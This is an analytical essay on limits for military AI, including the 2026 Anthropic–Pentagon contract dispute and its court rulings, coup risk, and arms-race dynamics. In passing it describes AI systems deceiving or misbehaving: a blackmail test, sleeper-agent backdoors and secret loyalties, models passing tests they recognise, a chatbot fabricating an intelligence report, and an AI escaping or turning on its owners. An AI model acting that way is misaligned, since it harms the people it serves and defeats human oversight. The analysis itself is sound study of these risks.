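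It is also hard to tell how well the limits have worked. The directive makes senior officials responsible for overseeing the development, testing and use of autonomous weapons. But the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the policy to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). People outside the Pentagon can't count how many designs officials rejected, or how often a weapon in the field stopped because it reached a limit.

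### When the harm lies in the advice

Campaign-planning software doesn't attack anything itself, so it doesn't fit the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS considers treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. That would bring planning software under the policy, but limits on area, time and target would still constrain it much less than they constrain a munition.

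A planner's area may be a whole theatre of war and its time several months. It may also satisfy a limit on every single strike and still produce a plan that breaks the limit's purpose. Suppose that no strike may have more than a 2 per cent chance of killing civilians. A plan with 40 such strikes complies. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one strike kills civilians is

1 − 0.98^40 = 0.55.

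A limit of 5 per cent on the whole plan would allow an average of about 0.13 per cent for each of the 40 strikes. A planner needs limits like this on totals, and someone has to track how much of the limit has been used when the software revises the plan halfway through.

Some harmful advice involves no forbidden strike. A planner can recommend fighting on when the enemy has offered good terms, or an advance that brings another country into the war. To rule out such an advance, designers could reject any plan with more than a 1 per cent chance of widening the war. This limit is harder to apply than a limit on where a munition can go, because it depends on a forecast rather than a measurement of position. If the planner's training data included no case of success widening a war, it would estimate the chance at zero and approve the plan. A forecast from a separate model, built by people who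 used different data, would be a better check.

The duty to stop or ask can be adapted more easily. A plan depends on assumptions, for example that a neighbouring state will stay neutral or that a bridge is still standing. If one of these fails, the software could suspend its recommendations and return the question to the commander. Designers could also borrow the idea behind Cicero's penalty, using the commander's approved plan as the anchor. If the software compared each revision with that plan instead of with the previous version, a long series of small changes would eventually require new approval.

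This matters more if people stop initiating each step. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and the new text describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as a future development, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own. The doctrine says such systems require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them.

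### Comparing a system with human decision-makers

Some decisions have no test like the one for HEAVY, because experienced people disagree about the right answer. DARPA's In the Moment programme, which began in 2022, studies such decisions in battlefield triage, where medics have more casualties than they can treat at once. Its researchers measure how closely a system's choices match those of a trusted person, and whether people are more willing to delegate to a system that decides as they would.

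Hu, Ray and colleagues published one result from this work in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). They wrote 62 triage scenarios and labelled the options by six attributes on which decision-makers differ, such as fairness and moral desert (the view that a casualty's own conduct should affect who gets help first). As in the MicroRTS test, they changed an instruction to see whether behaviour changed. They could shift the choices of open language models such as Llama 2 towards a given attribute. The scenarios were short written questions with a few listed options, so the result is only weak evidence of how a system would behave if it had to find its own options under fire.

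ASIMOV, a DARPA programme announced in 2024, aims to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. The programme doesn't build weapons, and its benchmarks would restrict a system only if someone refused to field it because it scored badly.

Such scores should be compared with how often experts agree with each other. If two good officers agree on 80 per cent of hard cases, a system that agrees with one of them 80 per cent of the time does as well as the other officer. But an average does not show which cases the system and the officer disagree on. A planning system could match its commander on 98 plans out of 100 and differ on the two that would start a wider war.

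Triage is also an easier subject than strategy. The medic and the system share the goal of keeping the casualty alive, and the casualty isn't trying to deceive either of them. In campaign planning, the enemy is trying to deceive both the officers and the system, and the most valuable advice may be a plan that no officer has thought of. Experts can judge such a plan once they see it, but they have no record of human choices to compare it with.

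### Testing for readiness

The Pentagon has long rated new equipment on a scale of Technology Readiness Levels, from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in operations. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that this scale misses much of what goes wrong with AI. A system could reach level 7, which requires a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose five additional gates that a system must pass before deployment. The first is alignment, meaning that the system's objectives and behaviour agree with the commander's goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement. The others cover test evidence, governance, data and the readiness of the people who will use it.

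To test alignment, a team would put the system through many scenarios designed to provoke forbidden actions or recommendations, and the system would fail if it produced even one. A loitering munition, for instance, would have to respect no-strike zones and ceasefires. Browne and Bailey accept that complete assurance is impossible and that deciding what counts as aligned enough is partly a value judgement. They also expect strict constraints to make some systems less effective, but they think the constraints are worth it. Their proposal covers narrow systems that perform specific tasks under human supervision, not a highly capable agent that runs a campaign.

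A gate like this would be useful for catching obvious faults. A system that attacks no-strike zones in a simulator shouldn't be used near real ones. But the MicroRTS executor could have passed on OFFENSE or HARASS, because it usually met the criterion whether or not it was following the command. A model that recognises tests could also pass.

The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, draws on safety engineering to argue that these systems can be usefully evaluated only for a specific use and setting. Developers of safety-critical equipment normally state a claim, set a threshold and collect evidence for the claim. Claims about military AI are often too vague to test this way. Sellers describe systems as "battle-tested" without saying what was tested or what result would have counted as failure.

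"The planner respects the commander's intent" is hard to test because almost any behaviour could fit it. A testable version might be that, in exercises against an enemy with a nuclear-armed ally, at most 1 per cent of the planner's recommendations include attacks on the ally's bases when the commander forbids them, and at least 30 per cent do when the commander gives no such order. About 300 independent runs without a violation would support the 1 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence. Meeting the 30 per cent threshold as well would show that the order makes a difference, which the MicroRTS success rates did not show. This evidence would apply only to one version of the planner in one kind of war, so a new model or enemy would require new tests.

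Someone also has to choose a threshold such as 99 per cent. AI Now Institute warns that, without legal standards, the companies and armed forces that want to use a system end up setting its thresholds. Commercial secrecy hides how developers built the model, and military classification hides how it performs in use. The institute concludes that armed forces should stop using AI until evidence supports the claims made for it. That remedy is sweeping, since it would cover maintenance software as well as targeting. The argument is much stronger for systems that select targets or recommend campaigns. Before approving one, a government could require that independent testers with security clearance see the model, the claims made for it and its failures.

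## Whose interests the system should serve

A tester who certifies that a system does what its creators want has to know which creators are meant. A developer and a state can want different things, and a system can be tied closely to the interests of one and only loosely to those of the other. Planning software that ranks its manufacturer's drones above better ones from a rival serves the company and harms the army. A ministry can put its own wishes ahead of a developer's by using a language model for a job that the developer thinks the model will do badly.

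### Soldiers who work or shirk

Economists analyse such conflicts with principal-agent theory. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ from its own and whose actions it can't fully see. The political scientist Peter Feaver applied the theory to armies in *Armed Servants* (2003), with civilian leaders as the principal and the military as the agent. In his terms, the military "works" when it does what the civilians want in the way they want it, and "shirks" when it follows its own preferences. A general who exaggerates the number of troops needed for an intervention he opposes is shirking, even if he works hard. Feaver argues that civilians have a right to be wrong, so officers may advise against a policy but not block it.

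The civilians decide how closely to monitor the military, and the military decides whether to work, given its chances of getting caught and punished. In simplified form, an officer works when

g < d × q × s.

Here g is what the officer gains by shirking, d is the chance that the civilians notice, q is the chance that they then punish it, and s is how much the punishment hurts. With g at 10, d at 0.3, q at 0.5 and s at 100, the expected punishment is 15, so the officer works. If the civilians monitor less closely and d falls to 0.15, the expected punishment falls to 7.5, so the officer shirks.

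The problem of hidden action also arises with machines. A commander who sees three plans doesn't see the hundreds the software discarded or know why it discarded them. In May 2026, at a US appeals court hearing on the Pentagon's use of the language model Claude, one judge called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

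Punishment carries over to models much less well. A model has no career or pension to lose. A threat to replace it matters only if it has a goal that replacement would frustrate, and then the threat may make matters worse, as the blackmail in Anthropic's test set in a fictional office showed. Unlike a president dealing with a general, developers can retrain a model to change what it tends to do. They can also put the same model through thousands of test situations. But retraining changes every copy, so a mistake affects the whole force at once.

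Conscience leads some officers to do their duty when nobody is watching, and some to refuse orders they consider criminal. A model can refuse orders too, but mostly because of how its developer trained it, so the refusal reflects the judgement of an unelected company. This became a central issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### An objective as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares an AI system's reward function to a contract. Contracts have gaps because nobody can foresee every event, and because some outcomes are too hard to describe or too vague for a court to check. An employee hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase even if the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for delivering boxes may knock the vase over. Law, custom and common sense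 fill the gaps in the employee's contract, and designers would have to give the robot some equivalent.

The comparison also explains why bigger rewards can backfire. When a job has two parts and the employer can measure only one, a large bonus for that part draws effort away from the other. An air-defence system that is heavily rewarded for each interception but not for checking an aircraft's identity has the same problem. A smaller reward for interceptions may produce better results than a larger one.

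Contract theory also deals with who decides in situations the contract doesn't cover, which a reward function doesn't settle. Someone who buys a lorry may use it for anything the law allows, while someone who licenses software may also have to accept the owner's conditions. In 2026 the Pentagon insisted on terms closer to those of a purchase, while Anthropic insisted on keeping two conditions.

### The "any lawful use" clause

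The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history of the dispute, mostly from uncontested facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) used a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

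That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department demanded that Anthropic drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

Hegseth then extended the department's demand to every contract for AI services. In the AI strategy of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), he gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to these contracts. He also told the department to use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications, and described moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

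Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given what a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He said the limits reflected knowledge of the product, including its "edge cases, and failure modes", and offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict the values its founders had built the company on.

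Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the department said in February that it did not want to use AI for either purpose. If that was true, the two sides were arguing less about what the military would do that year than about who could rule out those uses.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei. According to an account the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they treat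 the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments that needed time to replace them up to six months. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

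The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Michael also claimed in the memorandum that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that in December the company had told the department it would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. Department officials also argued that a supplier's values, built into a model by training, would "pollute" the supply chain. This argument was better than Michael's warning because it didn't depend on Anthropic having any access to Claude after delivery.

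Even then, the talks had not quite ended. On 4 March, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published. OpenAI stated in its July 2026 principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions.

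OpenAI's list of limits is longer on paper than Anthropic's. Either the department accepted limits from OpenAI that it had rejected from Anthropic, or OpenAI's contract words them differently. An outright ban on autonomous weapons binds the department even if the law changes, while a ban that applies only where law or policy requires human control adds little to "any lawful use". OpenAI's summary doesn't show which kind of ban its contract contains.

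### Two laws and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In late March a California judge temporarily blocked one designation, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. It weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts also reached opposite final rulings.

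| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

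In the California case, Anthropic rebutted the claim about sabotage by showing that it cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the military has it, or see what the military asks it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Judge Rita Lin held that the department could choose any supplier it liked but could not punish Anthropic for its opinions.

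The D.C. Circuit majority instead reasoned that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as "manipulating" it under the law, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Gregory Katsas had raised a related point in May, saying that the department would soon need a newer model and that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A buyer who has tested one version doesn't know what the developer will put into the next.

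Both courts considered two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and an Anthropic executive later questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority thought such evidence made it reasonable to fear a refusal during an operation, when lives could depend on the model. Details in Lin's order weaken this inference. The health agency was using the ordinary commercial model, Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Amodei had told the department that he had no objection to the operation.

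The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the law. She warned that otherwise the government could label any contractor a risk for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked.

The majority's worry about hidden training is reasonable, but it applies to every developer, not just Anthropic. They all train their models to refuse some things, and every buyer has trouble seeing what training has done. The department tests each new Claude model before using it, and Lin noted that the department never explained why this testing wouldn't be enough. It could have answered that tests miss things, especially when a model recognises that it is being tested, but that answer would also apply to OpenAI's models.

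On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

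At the start of December 2026, Anthropic still had its California injunction, but the designation under the other law let the department keep Claude out of its contracts, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains. The department was already well into replacing Claude in September, when *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the schedule.

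Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the military no longer used Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he describes are much broader than the two prohibitions in the court record.

### The best case for each side

The government's best case holds even if Anthropic means well. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not a software company's board. If five suppliers each keep their own list of exceptions, an army that combines their models has to work within five private policies, and an officer may discover one of them during a battle. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government at the D.C. Circuit, objects in a statement from the institute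 to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Feaver's principle that civilian leaders have a right to be wrong supports Thayer, because if they may overrule a general who thinks a policy unwise, it is hard to see why they should defer to a contractor.

Anthropic's best argument starts from its knowledge of its own model. A developer that has seen its model fail in testing should be free not to sell it for a use in which failure kills people, just as a tyre manufacturer may specify a maximum speed without claiming authority over where people drive.

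"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. Much of the restraint on US autonomous weapons comes from Directive 3000.09, which the department writes and can rewrite, so for those weapons "any lawful use" partly means any use that the buyer permits itself. In an October brief, seventeen former national security officials wrote that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes "invites a supply-chain risk designation" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

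"Veto" is a poor description of Anthropic's usage policy, which was only a contract term. The company couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so it might not have found out if the department had broken it. A refusal that developers train into the model is different because it takes effect without legal action. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is strongest against such refusals, particularly ones the buyer doesn't know about.

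Anthropic's claim is stronger for weapons than for surveillance, because it has real evidence about whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer. Legislators should mostly be the ones to decide whether a government may assemble a profile of every citizen, even if Anthropic is right that the law is out of date. The department had a good reason to buy from someone else, but that reason doesn't justify banning a contractor from using Claude in unrelated civilian work.

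### When the system is too loyal

Settling the dispute entirely in the government's favour would leave another risk, because a government isn't a single person either. A system can be strongly bound to a president or a general but only weakly to the state.

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make it easier to seize power. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, police and officials, many of whom may refuse. In August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. AI systems that could replace soldiers, police and officials would remove this obstacle.

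Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could openly insist on military AI that obeys him personally. Someone with access to a system's training could give it a secret loyalty, which it would hide until the time came to act on it. Or a small group could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or cyber attack, and use it to plan the coup.

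Some arithmetic shows why replacing people matters so much. Imagine a coup that needs 20 unit commanders, each of whom would go along with probability 0.8. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is

0.8^20 ≈ 0.01.

If copies of one AI model run all 20 units, they will probably all comply or all refuse. The plotters' chance is then about 0.8, or close to 1 if they chose the model for its obedience. Buying from three developers whose models behave independently would lower it to 0.8³, or about 0.51. The figure for human commanders is too low, because officers watch each other and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning, though the plotters still have to persuade them.

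This argument concerns future systems. No army can yet do without most of its soldiers, and a planning tool on GenAI.mil can't physically seize a parliament building. There is slightly more evidence for secret loyalties, because Anthropic's sleeper agent models still showed their planted behaviour after safety training, though the researchers weren't testing loyalty to a person.

Trump's June memorandum asked for AI that respects the chain of command. This is a sensible protection against a rogue colonel, but it doesn't protect against whoever is at the top of the chain.

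### Refusing unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to obey both the law and their principals. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law for the people they serve. Human officials have reasons not to act as henchmen, such as conscience and fear of prison. An AI agent may have neither, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build in the restraint, especially in agents that do government work.

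Soldiers already have a version of this duty. US military law presumes that an order is lawful, but it doesn't excuse a soldier who carries out an obviously criminal one. A model with the same duty is compatible with "any lawful use" in theory, because it would refuse only unlawful uses. In practice, officers nearly always believe, or at least claim, that their orders are lawful. When the model disagrees, it would refuse mid-operation, which is what the department told the D.C. Circuit it feared.

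The system could also misjudge which orders are unlawful. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and that the system recognises 90 per cent of those but also refuses 1 per cent of the lawful ones. For every 10,000 orders, it would rightly refuse about one and wrongly refuse about 100. If an air-defence battery did not fire at 1 per cent of incoming missiles, people would be killed, and officers would soon demand a way to turn the refusals off.

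A narrower duty to refuse only obviously criminal orders works better. A system with this duty might refuse 60 per cent of unlawful orders and wrongly refuse one lawful order in 100,000, in which case six out of seven refusals would be right. It would miss subtler crimes, but an order to arrest the legislature is the kind of obvious crime it is meant to refuse.

A system with a duty to refuse unlawful orders may still obey one if the people giving it lie about it. A plotter could tell the system that terrorists have taken over the parliament. Like the Patriot crew in 2003, the system would have the power to refuse but no independent information. An enemy could also exploit the duty by making a legitimate target look like a hospital, so that the system refuses to attack it.

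The law may also be unclear. In a constitutional crisis, both sides usually claim to be acting legally. Three federal judges spent months, with full briefing, on whether Hegseth's second designation was lawful, but split two to one. A system that received the March order to remove Claude would have had to guess whether it was lawful.

How a system refuses therefore matters as much as when. If it declines openly and passes the order to a person, a wrong refusal wastes some time, and anyone who wants to go ahead has to find people willing to carry out the order. A system that pretends to comply or sabotages the operation takes the decision away from everyone. But open refusal leaves the decision with people only while there are enough of them to take over. As an army automates more of its force, a refusal can do more to stop a coup, but a mistaken one can also do more damage in a war.

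A president who controls a model's training can also retrain it to remove the refusals that its developer trained into it. Any protection against a coup would therefore have to cover training too. For example, a second body that the president can't dismiss could be required to approve each new version before the armed forces use it.

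## How competition between states loosens the limits

Requiring a second body to approve each new version of a model would make a coup harder, but it would also delay every update. If approval took two months and a rival state updated its models every month, officers would be working with older software than their opponents. Most limits on military AI have a similar drawback. Human review slows decisions, a penalty for unusual moves rules out some good ones, and testing keeps a system out of use for months. The drawbacks are immediate, while the benefit, such as avoiding an accidental war, is uncertain, may come years later, and is hard to see even then. The rival may also refuse the same limit.

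A small game with invented numbers shows how two states can give up a limit that both would like to keep. Blue and Red each decide whether a person must spend an hour reviewing every plan. A state that drops the review while its rival keeps it gains 10 from acting faster, and the rival loses 10. Each state that drops the review also raises the risk of an accidental war, which lowers each state's score by 6 on average.

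| | Red keeps the review | Red drops the review |
|---|---|---|
| Blue keeps the review | Blue 0, Red 0 | Blue −16, Red 4 |
| Blue drops the review | Blue 4, Red −16 | Blue −12, Red −12 |

Red and Blue each do better by dropping the review, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and end up with −12 each, although both would prefer 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Dropping the review pays whenever

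a > r,

where a is the military advantage and r is the accident risk that a state creates for itself. The equal risk it creates for its rival doesn't enter the calculation. But if dropping the review also makes the system unreliable, so that a falls from 10 to 5, both states do better by keeping it, with or without an agreement. Much of the dispute over military AI is about the relative size of a and r, and a state needs only to believe that a is larger.

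### The US strategy of January 2026

In the Department of War's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth openly ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". He argues this because he sees military AI as a race in which "speed wins", but he doesn't define alignment or estimate either risk.

Several provisions put this judgement into practice. The Pentagon's AI office must report monthly on how fast its seven leading projects, including Agent Network, deploy their systems. It has 30 days to field new commercial models, and meeting that deadline is a primary criterion in deciding which ones to buy. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and the board's power might extend to the department's own rules, such as Directive 3000.09. The "any lawful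 use" clause in Hegseth's document also removes the limits suppliers place on use.

Deployment speed is a proxy too. The strategy bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Usage is easy to count, but a planning system that quickly produces confident plans may attract more users than one that often requires the commander to clarify the goal. The public text doesn't require reports of how often a system departs from its orders, although the classified annexes might. An official who waives a test improves a number that the deputy secretary will see this month, but none of the monthly numbers will show a fault that the test would have found.

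One argument for speed is that falling behind is dangerous. If enemy drones change tactics every week and an air defence takes a year to update, people die because of the delay. A state that seems weak may also invite an attack it could have deterred.

Hegseth also wants operators to try systems early and report back within days, because use reveals faults. The argument is sound for rare faults. If a fault appears once in 10,000 uses, 300 tests have about a 3 per cent chance of finding it, but 100,000 staff who each use the model once a day would encounter it about ten times a day. Ordinary use is also a better guide than testing to models that behave well when they recognise a test.

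Learning from use works best when each failure does little harm and somebody notices it, as when a chatbot misquotes a regulation. If a planning model recommends a disastrous attack, there may be no later chance to apply the lesson. Campaign planning also produces evidence slowly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 breaks an order, a headquarters needs about 3,000 recommendations without a violation. At 50 a month, that takes five years, during which a model updated monthly would change about 60 times.

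An incident from spring 2026 partly supports both sides. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a CNN report with four sources, describes how an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found that it had no basis. The Pentagon declined to comment. If the account is right, using the chatbot did reveal the fault, but only because a senior analyst still had time to reread the report.

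Lower safety thresholds can also weaken the force that adopts them, because an air defence system is less useful than its interception rate suggests if its own side's pilots fear it. Within days of a Patriot battery shooting down a British Tornado in 2003, a US F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it.

Hegseth's ranking of the two risks is therefore unlikely to hold for every kind of military AI. Speed probably matters more for office software and for equipment that jams enemy drones, where failures are frequent, visible and fairly minor. The need for speed is a much weaker reason to skip testing an AI planner whose worst mistakes are rare and irreversible.

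### China's stated policy

China's official papers are more cautious than the US strategy, but they are diplomatic documents and don't show which limits the Chinese armed forces apply in practice. In a December 2021 position paper, China asked states to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. Yet its 2019 defence white paper had already described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and its armed forces have invested heavily in preparing for it.

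In a 2022 paper for the UN weapons talks, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout their task, can't be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want a weapon with all five. A drone with a working off switch would fall outside the definition even if it chose all its own targets.

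Chinese experts seem to have doubts about their country's position in military AI. In 2024, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on AI and warfare, which described technical obstacles to China's use of military AI, including problems with data and testing. If planners on each side think they may be behind, both sides have a reason to hurry, whichever is ahead.

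Some Chinese advisers have also rejected recent calls from American AI companies to slow down. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports on a forum in Hong Kong where Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, put development above everything else. But he favoured restrictions on systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own objectives. Another adviser, Gong Ke, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. They were discussing AI in general, so their views are only indirect evidence about military policy.

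### Turchin and Denkenberger's argument

In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger argued that competition could eventually go beyond loosening limits and turn AI built for a peaceful purpose into military AI. They had in mind systems far more capable than today's, which can improve themselves and act worldwide.

The argument starts with a goal that has no limit in space or time, such as creating as many happy people as possible. An AI system pursuing such a goal will get in the way of others who want something different. These others may include its owners, who could switch it off, as well as states, other development teams and other AI systems.

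Rivals give an AI system a reason to acquire weapons. Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation broadly, as creating the means to kill opponents or change their will without negotiation, together with a strategy for winning. A system that doesn't militarise may lose to one that does, so even a system with many different values may have to concentrate on victory for a while, much as civilians become soldiers in wartime. Winning is also easier to measure than happiness, which makes it a convenient goal to optimise.

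An AI that rebels early has to escape its owners while still improving itself, and it makes enemies of the people who could have repaired it. An AI that cooperates with its owners avoids both problems, so Turchin and Denkenberger expect cooperative projects to pull ahead. They think armed forces are the owners most likely to help an AI gain power over the outside world. The AI could still turn on its owners after they had won together.

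Finally, preparing for war displaces the system's original purpose, because there is always another possible enemy, including later AI systems and even aliens. A system that has spent years building weapons also has tools better suited to violence than to negotiation. Turchin and Denkenberger compare such a system to the Soviet Union, which they say spent vast resources on its armed forces instead of workers' welfare.

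In the terms used for the supply road, U (what the creators get) falls while R (the score) rises, because the system now scores itself on strength. This could happen even if the system started with exactly the goal its creators wanted and its owners approved every step. For this reason, Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that solving the alignment problem would be enough to make AI safe.

Rival systems add a danger that is not visible in any single system's objective. Suppose Blue's system protects only Blue's people and treats everyone else as an enemy, and Red's system does the same for Red's people. Each protects millions of people, but no one is protected by both, so everyone in the world is a target of at least one. Together, the two systems are as threatening as one system with the goal of killing everyone.

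The danger depends on how each system treats people outside both sides' armed forces. If both systems must spare civilians and neutral countries, nearly everyone is protected from both, and only combatants are deliberate targets. Testers who examined one system at a time could easily miss the danger, because one side's system might pass every test of whether it protects that side.

### Do the premises hold?

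The argument depends on an unbounded goal, but most military tasks have limits. An air-defence battery protects one place, and an order to hold a road may expire within days. A system with such a task has little reason to prepare for aliens. But "keep the country safe" has no end date, and "dominance", which the US strategy names as an aim, is relative, so no amount of strength guarantees it if the rival keeps improving. A state can therefore have an unbounded goal itself and pursue it by giving its systems one bounded task after another.

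A long arms race also requires several near-equal systems, since a system far ahead of its rivals could win without one. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within a year, the second success would come about eight hours after the first. But they concede that most AI teams work on narrower systems. If ten capable teams succeeded at random times within ten years, the average gap would be about 11 months, which might be enough for the leader to stay ahead.

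Current American and Chinese chatbots seem close in quality. Huxiu cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, in which the leading American model scored 1,503 on a public ranking and ByteDance's best model scored 1,464. With that gap, users would prefer the American model only about 55 per cent of the time. But the ranking measures which answers people like, so it is weak evidence of how well the models can plan a military campaign or how many copies each country has the chips to run.

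The least certain premise is that states will give up control. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a character in a 1959 Stanisław Lem novel who predicts that military computers will push parliaments aside, because a debate about funding gives the other side time to take the lead. Real governments have strong reasons to resist this, since their leaders want to stay in charge. They could still lose control gradually, by giving officers an hour to review a plan, then ten minutes, and then only enough time to read a summary. Competition can encourage each step even if no government decides to hand control of a war to AI.

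Recent philosophical work has also questioned the idea that nearly any capable AI would seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to examine agents whose desires are chosen at random. He finds that they tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more choices open later. He doesn't find that they generally tend to acquire resources or preserve themselves, and he concludes that the tendencies he does find only weakly support predictions of catastrophe.

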